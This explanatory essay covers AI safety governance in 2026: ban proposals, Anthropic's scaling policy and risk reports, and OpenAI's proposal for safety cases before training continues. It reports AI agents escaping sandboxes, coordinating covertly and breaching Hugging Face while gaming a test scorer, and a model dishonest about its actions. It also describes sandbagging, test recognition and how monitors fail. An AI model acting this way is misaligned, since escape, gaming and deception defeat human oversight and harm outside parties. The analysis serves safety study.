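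The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has dealt with some of these problems. It attaches probabilities to words, so that "very likely" means at least 90%, and governments approve its summaries line by line. Campaigners could similarly define "safely" as a stated probability and name the body that would judge whether it had been met. They would probably lose signatures, since people who agree with Russell and people who agree with Fry could not all accept the same number.

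Public buy-in raises a different problem, because the public might reject a perfectly safe AI to keep their jobs. FLI's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which goes too far, because someone can want regulation and still want to win the race. The 64% figure is more informative because it suggests that many people would leave the safety question to scientists, though the poll covered only one country.

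### Agreeing about a machine nobody may build

Hanson's point that people know hardly anything about future AIs suggests an objection to requiring scientific consensus before a ban ends. If scientists have to observe a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and the ban prevents anyone from building one, they will never agree, and a ban meant to be temporary will be permanent.

But scientists have sometimes agreed that something was safe before anyone had tried it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that the nitrogen in the air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it, and went ahead. When people later worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create something that would destroy the Earth, physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic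 collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

People can sometimes agree about an untested machine. The physicists at Los Alamos had a well-tested theory to rely on, and those at the collider had a natural experiment. AI researchers have neither for superintelligence, so agreement would probably have to wait for the kind of science that Soares wants. He doubts that institutions could recognise a real solution without it. Nobody knows whether that science would take ten years or a hundred.

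Researchers would still have plenty to study during a ban. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls today's AIs "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He was arguing for a slowdown, but his point also helps supporters of a ban, since the MIRI treaty lets people keep existing AIs. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, or propose raising the limits a little at a time. Scientists would then only have to agree about the next step, which makes a consensus easier to imagine, although small steps don't remove the problem of whether safety results will transfer to the first AI able to take over.

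Another way to gather evidence faster would be to have AIs do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today. But they expect the problem to be too hard for early AIs to solve quickly, and more capable AIs to be more dangerous. People would also need either AIs already disposed to help or a way to get useful work out of AIs that weren't. They call the plan an irresponsible gamble. Their argument is reasonable if the alternative is a ban that holds, but rejecting the plan also rules out what might be the quickest way to end a ban.

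Some of the campaigners wouldn't mind a permanent ban. In the FLI press release, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", because AI tools that people can control would bring the benefits more safely. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral. They can accept that the consensus may never come. That possibility is a more serious objection for Bengio, who talks about advancing safely towards superintelligence, and for Scher and colleagues, whose plan ends with a stage called "Safe implementation of superintelligence".

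The ban might also end because it stopped working. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed to train an AI of a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, an AI that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take

10²⁴ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹.

One H100, a common AI chip, could do that in about ten hours at half its top speed. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, though they admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. Even slow, secret progress would gradually weaken the treaty.

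They foresee that world leaders may eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project has a 40% chance of succeeding, and that its AI would then have a 90% chance of killing everyone. Keeping the ban would carry a 36% risk of everyone dying. If a careful public project carried a 30% risk and would certainly finish first, a government trying to keep people alive would choose it, even though no scientist called it safe. The ban would end without anyone meeting the condition for lifting it, because the alternative was more dangerous, which is also why Yudkowsky would have accepted even odds in 2022.

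### Asking for time instead

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked for something much weaker than a ban. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", has 1,224 signatures and asks the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

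Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories want the ability to slow AI down, but they don't ask anyone to use it yet or say how high the risk would have to be. This helps explain how both OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse the letter. Mowshowitz, who is much gloomier than the companies, also endorsed it and said it noticeably increased his hope of survival. He has a point that this ability is worth having before people agree on when to use it. Governments would need much of the same toolset to enforce a ban.

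Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), writing that companies must slow the improvement of their AIs now so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He had previously hoped that investing in prevention would be enough. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AIs had begun helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks that went beyond their task.

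He doesn't ask for a halt. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with roughly an employee's access. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He also supports keeping advanced chips from China. He believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

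That is a fraction of the decades in the MIRI treaty, but it could still require a sharp slowdown. If AIs would reach a critical level of ability in one year at the present pace, gaining one more year means halving the pace, and gaining two means cutting it to a third. When the time ran out, nobody would have to show that an AI was safe. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices and help assess the alignment of its AIs. That is useful, but a company that had promised too little could keep every promise and still be building something far too dangerous.

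Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the person making the proposal. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race while it prepares to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself. The objection is only partly fair, since Amodei also wants laws and presents agreements between companies as a stopgap while legislators catch up. But the companies would still set the first standards themselves, without the public buy-in that FLI's signatories demand.

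In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Amodei's competitors Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed his essay, but that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese response was to call the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China, which would each hold a veto under the MIRI treaty, thus turned down a far milder request. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, so for now a ban that nobody can lift is less likely than no ban at all.

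In November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that people can never reduce risks to "precisely zero" but can make them "very small" with the right choices. He doesn't specify how small in that passage. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's AIs, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. So both men could accept some risk and still disagree about whether any AI that Anthropic wanted to build was safe enough.

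## Anthropic's safety policy and risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has had a written safety standard, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Anthropic originally promised in it not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 it gave up that promise for cases where less careful competitors are close behind. It now publishes regular reports on how dangerous its AIs are.

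### The promise to pause

The last version to contain the original promise was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It listed dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards that each would require:

| Threshold | What the AI can do | What Anthropic required of itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Protection against misuse, and against theft of the model by non-state attackers |
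| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Stricter safeguards, not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Protection against theft by non-state attackers, and an "affirmative case" about the AI's aims |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the scaling of AI | At least protection against theft by states, and probably an affirmative case |

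Anthropic had the burden of proving that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If it then couldn't provide the safeguards or an adequate substitute, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until it had secured that model against theft. Anthropic expected that temporary substitutes would nearly always be enough.

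The affirmative case came closest to what pessimists ask for. Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from an AI with the wrong aims and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Its evidence would cover the AI's abilities, its aims and how it was monitored. This is roughly a safety case, except that Anthropic would judge its own argument and never said how much risk was acceptable.

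The promise also had an exception in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did this, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had already dropped a 2023 promise to define the next level of safeguards in advance. In its list of changes, Anthropic says that keeping this promise would have added unnecessary complexity.

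By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble applying the thresholds. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

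### Why Anthropic changed it

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it said that the safeguards for its higher thresholds "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It had half expected this in 2023, but had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time AIs became that capable. As an example, it cited RAND, a research organisation, which considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model against the most capable state hackers. So the clearest impossible standard in Anthropic's policy concerned theft of an AI, and pessimists hadn't imposed it.

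Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that an AI crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more capable models were available. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. It could have kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

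Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that a careful company that stops developing AI could leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Some arithmetic shows why this reasoning is both tempting and dangerous. Suppose that five companies each build an AI with an independent 50% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is

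1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

If one of the five companies stops, the risk is still 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only three percentage points, so all five can justify continuing. Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this reasoning. It requires the company to say when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution small. If the company relies heavily on the comparison with competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company, must both approve.

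Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own biological weapons filters than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

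The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits of the company's AIs justify the remaining risk. Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and the public version leaves out so much that outside researchers couldn't judge its conclusions.

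Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race where one competitor is careless. Anthropic later clarified that it may pause whenever it likes, but it has not promised to do so outside these two situations.

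Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change by pointing out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also thought it was better, on balance, to admit constraints than to retain promises nobody would honour. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* that Anthropic would now release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first. In a companion article, *Dive Into The Details*, he called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and decides for itself what counts as a strong argument. GovAI has a good point about honesty, but a pessimist can agree with it and still be alarmed, because Anthropic is describing a race that it won't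 leave on its own.

### The August 2026 report as an argument

Anthropic wrote its first report on sabotage as practice for an affirmative case. Anthropic (2025) reviewed Claude Opus 4 and found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In a summary on its research blog, Anthropic said the exercise was not a safety case, because its staff were only describing the risk as they saw it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AIs for dangerous abilities, agreed with the conclusion after reading unredacted drafts.

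The newest successor, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long. Its section on misaligned AIs mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable, unreleased AI that Anthropic's researchers use heavily. The worry is that an AI people rely on might make a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by manipulating the training of its successors or the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe. An earlier report also considered sabotage at other AI companies and in major governments.

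Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, which in simpler words are:

1. The AIs are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.
2. The flaws in their aims that Anthropic knows about will do little harm on average.
3. The AIs are very unlikely to have severe flaws that nobody has noticed and that affect their behaviour everywhere.
4. Severe hidden flaws that appear only in certain contexts will do little harm on average.
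5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known flaws and from those that appear only in certain contexts.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from a hidden flaw that affects behaviour everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered enough threats.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately given an AI bad aims is low.

The claim about covert abilities matters most. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed an earlier model on abilities that included reasoning without writing the steps down, keeping secrets, and acting both carefully and decisively. Even an AI with terrible aims will probably give itself away before it can do much damage if it does these things badly.

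The main safeguards are monitoring and restrictions. Automated systems scan records of what the AIs have done, people review changes to code, and closed test environments confine AIs during training and evaluation. Anthropic considers reversible and irreversible damage separately, because finding a problem afterwards helps only if the damage can be undone. It also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which an AI deliberately does slightly poor work across many tasks so that no single piece looks suspicious.

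Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its AIs have severe, pervasive flaws that nobody has noticed. It judges such flaws "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately on its tests of the AIs' aims. It judges them "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with training deliberately designed to go wrong, and separately on what it knows about how it trained these AIs. Taking all four together, it judges such flaws "very unlikely".

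How much the four reasons add up to depends on whether they can all be wrong together. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an analyst starts from even odds, and that each "unlikely" reason on its own would reduce the probability of such a flaw to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" reason to 35%. These probabilities correspond to odds of 1/4 and 7/13. If the reasons are independent, the combined odds are

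1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 × 1/4 ≈ 0.018,

which is a probability of about 1.8%. But if severe flaws simply don't show up in anything that Anthropic measures, the four reasons may be worth little more than one, and the probability stays near 20%. If safeguards then have a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe, the remaining risk is 0.7% in the first case and 8% in the second. Both are far below Yudkowsky's 50% and far above Russell's 1 in 100 million per year.

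Anthropic admits four doubts, and they suggest that its premises aren't independent:

- Its AIs might have stronger covert abilities than it believes.
- Their abilities or behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.
- They might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Flaws that appear only in certain contexts might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

An AI that recognised when it was being tested, for example, could hide its abilities as well as its aims. This would weaken several of the eight claims at once, just as the failure of a shared power supply can disable two aircraft systems that engineers had assumed were independent.

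### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AIs between releasing Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating went from "very low" to "low". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests.

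Anthropic says on its website that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but neither the policy nor the eight claims contains a probability. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold, and can't compare "low" with the limits that regulators or pessimists have proposed. Words can still show whether the risk rose or fell, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a change that made its own AIs look worse.

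It also revised a February rating for a different reason. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filters against biological weapons hadn't been running on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that one internal setting had switched off both the filters and the record of their alerts for eleven months. It adds that about 50,000 contractors had exchanged nearly 133 million messages with the AIs, and that many of the firms that hired them couldn't have screened out even an unskilled malicious applicant.

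Anthropic had another model check all the exchanges afterwards. The model flagged 1,197, including 757 from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. People read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and concluded that there were now more likely to be other such problems it didn't know about.

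This resembles the FAA's example of a backup that has stopped working without anyone noticing. The February argument relied on filters that Anthropic believed were on, but the fault that disabled them also disabled the alarm. The filters failed even though no superintelligence was trying to defeat them. The failure is good evidence for the pessimists' view that safeguards can share a weakness nobody has thought of, though Anthropic did find and fix this one.

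Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the section on misaligned AIs and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. According to Clubic, the model took 24 minutes and judged the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed. This praise is weak evidence, since an AI hiding bad aims would probably have given it too. The model's criticism is more useful because people can check it. It wrote that one passage was more reassuring than the evidence justified, because a mechanism for excluding certain data had repeatedly failed.

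### Whether this is the argument pessimists want

For present AIs, Anthropic's reports come fairly close to a credible safety argument. They state premises that outsiders can challenge, and some have. METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. But it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in use for weeks without a major incident. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR has since questioned the methodology of another risk report, while again agreeing that the risk is low. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, he notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but didn't.

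Weeks of uneventful use are sensible evidence of safety for a model like Opus 4.6, but nobody could have such evidence before a first critical try.

Pessimists object that the reports cover the wrong AIs. Few of them think that a present Claude model will kill everyone, and an argument that relies on a model being weak stops working once models are strong. Anthropic partly agrees. It says in its policy that a case against sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", and that developers will need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. A superintelligence would have strong covert abilities, so the first of the eight claims would be false, and it could probably also defeat the monitoring. The safety argument would then depend almost entirely on showing that its aims were acceptable, which Soares thinks people can't do without a mature science.

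Anthropic reassesses the risk as its AIs improve. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic publishes a discussion of how a significantly more capable public model changes the latest Risk Report, but not necessarily a full new report. For an important internal model, the discussion may come up to 30 days after Anthropic decides that one is needed, when the company may already be using the model. Anthropic has a review process before internal use, but outsiders may learn of the risk only afterwards.

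Frequent reports keep the evidence current, but findings about one model may still not transfer to a larger one. Anthropic admits that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and reporting more often won't remove that problem.

The industry-wide column of version 3.0 contains a standard that many pessimists would recognise. Anthropic thinks that once AIs can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that these AIs don't have dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Analysts should allow for the possibility that the AIs have manipulated much of the evidence. The standard is demanding, but it doesn't require zero failure. Anthropic recommends it to all developers and says that it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI without others' help.

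That stage may be near. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts a doubled rate of progress as crossing the threshold if AI research by AIs plausibly explains much of it and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic told investors that it might cross it soon but hadn't yet found that any current model had done so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. METR's estimate ranges from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so Anthropic may be right.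 But the company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and it has reworded that threshold twice since February.

At the end of November, Amodei said that Anthropic had slowed its work on new models by six weeks and was moving more staff to safety. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company will review the delay in January and extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The old policy was more specific, because it named the safeguards that had to be in place before training could resume.

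## OpenAI's 2026 proposal to require safety cases before training continues

Anthropic's reports assess AIs that it has already trained. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed that developers should have to document the risks before they continue training their most advanced AIs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complications emerge at each level of ability.

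The proposal covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an AI attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. A week before the proposal, an AI escaped OpenAI's control during this stage, and a much larger escape happened during a test in July.

### Two escapes and a cancelled release

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

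A false assumption about isolation matters a great deal in a test of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If the agents are isolated, about 1.2 of them will escape on average. If the first to escape can tell all the others, and they follow, the average is about 840. An analyst who wrongly assumed isolation would correctly estimate the chance of an escape but underestimate the average number of agents that escape by a factor of 700.

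In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and monitor more of its AIs' activity. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

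In September an agent reached the internet during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models. It also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor because it wasn't always honest about what it had done. She said it also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman described the cancellation as a normal business decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users.

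OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had barred internet access, set teams of AI agents to look for ways out, and fixed the flaws they found. Three days before the restart, OpenAI had proposed requiring safety cases, but the newspaper's account doesn't mention one.

### What the escapes say about safety standards

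The July incident supports the view that a safety argument should rest on a few tested assumptions. OpenAI ran the test assuming that its agents were isolated, and they weren't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. The company now combines several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent or limit the harm. Yudkowsky's fictional security expert Coral would ask whether one weakness could defeat several layers at once, as with her seven keys in seven places.

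But people who trust that mistakes can be corrected can also cite the incident. OpenAI investigated, published what it found and changed how it trains its AIs. It also tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. During the actual incident, OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

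The replay is weak evidence because engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch. The September incident was a better test, since the monitor had to detect a new escape. It flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person started to review the alert three minutes later. But containment had failed again, about a month after OpenAI announced that it had strengthened containment.

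METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, one of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. A company can't learn from failures that an AI manages to hide. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years and oversaw safety reports for 12 of its launches, resigned that autumn. He argued that releasing AIs and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI laboratories to have enough redundancy that no individual's mistake can cause a catastrophe, as in nuclear plants and busy airports. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety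 employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that they currently have "far less redundancy and rigor than this". His demand is close to the FAA's rule about single failures.

### What a developer would have to show

Safety cases usually concern the decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI's version would support a narrower claim, roughly that a developer can start or continue a particular training run without unacceptable risk. OpenAI describes the cases as "evidence-based arguments about risk", but its introduction doesn't say how low the risk must be.

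The technical argument has three parts. The table combines details from Bu Shuqing of Wallstreetcn, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, with Mowshowitz's outline:

| Part | What the developer has to argue | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment training | Training is unlikely to teach the AI to misbehave | Manual and automated reviews of the training data, analysis of earlier runs, worst-case tests, and a measure of how often the AI recognises that it is in a test |
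| Containment | The AI is unlikely to get out | Repeated attacks on the sandbox, the computers that host it and every service the AI could reach, using versions of the AI saved during training |
| Monitoring | People will notice misbehaviour in time to stop it | Monitors that catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and a deadline for answering urgent alerts |

Much of the first part concerns "reward hacking", in which an AI earns its reward by cheating. If a task has a loophole that the grader misses, training rewards the AI for exploiting it. OpenAI therefore wants developers to find and fix faulty tasks, partly by using other AIs to look for them.

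The proposal would also stop automated graders from seeing an AI's written reasoning. This is a sensible response to Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that training can teach an AI to hide its bad thoughts, though it doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is honest.

The second part would also require developers to keep tamper-proof records of the AI's activity. Under the third, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. OpenAI had already introduced a similar practice in August. According to Help Net Security, staff who received an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the AIs it covered. This is a substantial increase, but a company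 could accept it and continue training.

### Who would judge the argument

After the training team had written its case, another employee would look for flaws in it and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which the team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research lead or vice-president, would then review the case. Bu reports that each of them could veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for the case, and for any incident, in their performance reviews.

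OpenAI's internal oversight bodies could read the safety case, and auditors would have enough access to check its claims. OpenAI would have a plan ready to pause all affected training runs if someone found a problem that undermined the argument, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, OpenAI would look for the cause and publish its findings.

These rules are stricter than a promise to be careful, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when OpenAI's staff or customers use the finished AI. Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the AI. OpenAI's introduction and the accounts by Bu, Mowshowitz and The Indian Express give no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and they mention no requirement to prove that the AI is safe or to explain how its network works. The proposal is therefore far from a zero-failure standard. Without a stated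 limit, it is hard to tell how demanding the proposal is, since one executive might veto a run at a 1% risk and another approve it at 10%.

The guidelines do call for a complete account of the remaining risks. Mowshowitz is uneasy about relying on such lists, and doubts that all the measures together would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give the board and technical staff vetoes as well. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the AI's aims, and the next attempt may succeed.

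Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, gives another reason why such lists may not be enough. Safety engineers first define the boundary of the system they are responsible for and the conditions in which people will use it. They usually consider harm from intended use, not from an adversary. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. In July, the attack came from inside the system whose safety OpenAI was responsible for, and the harm occurred outside it. Unlike aviation's rules, a safety case for a capable AI can't leave out sabotage.

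Outside evaluators have begun to test some more specific claims. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess: that training didn't encourage the AIs to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that the AIs haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

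The claim about detectability largely determines how much the others are worth. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that an AI is subversive, and that a subversive AI would have made one attempt by now. If monitors detect an attempt with probability *d* and have found nothing, the chance that the AI is subversive falls to

0.2(1 − *d*) ÷ [0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8].

At *d* = 90% this is 2.4%, but at *d* = 50% it is 11%. If the monitors can't detect attempts at all, it is still 20%, even if the record looks clean.

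Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

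OpenAI said on 18 November that it had introduced safety cases, but it appears not to have published a completed one by the start of December. Outsiders can therefore criticise the guidelines, but they can't yet see what OpenAI accepts as a good enough argument.

### Why Greenblatt expects companies to fall short

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered a much stricter standard in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025). A high-assurance case has to show, in a form others can audit, that a company's AIs are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests limiting this risk to 0.25% over the company's lifetime. HSE's outer limit for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, adds up to 0.25% over 25 years. Greenblatt chose his figure partly by weighing the danger of going ahead against the lives lost while people wait, and he is sympathetic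 to a limit of 1%.

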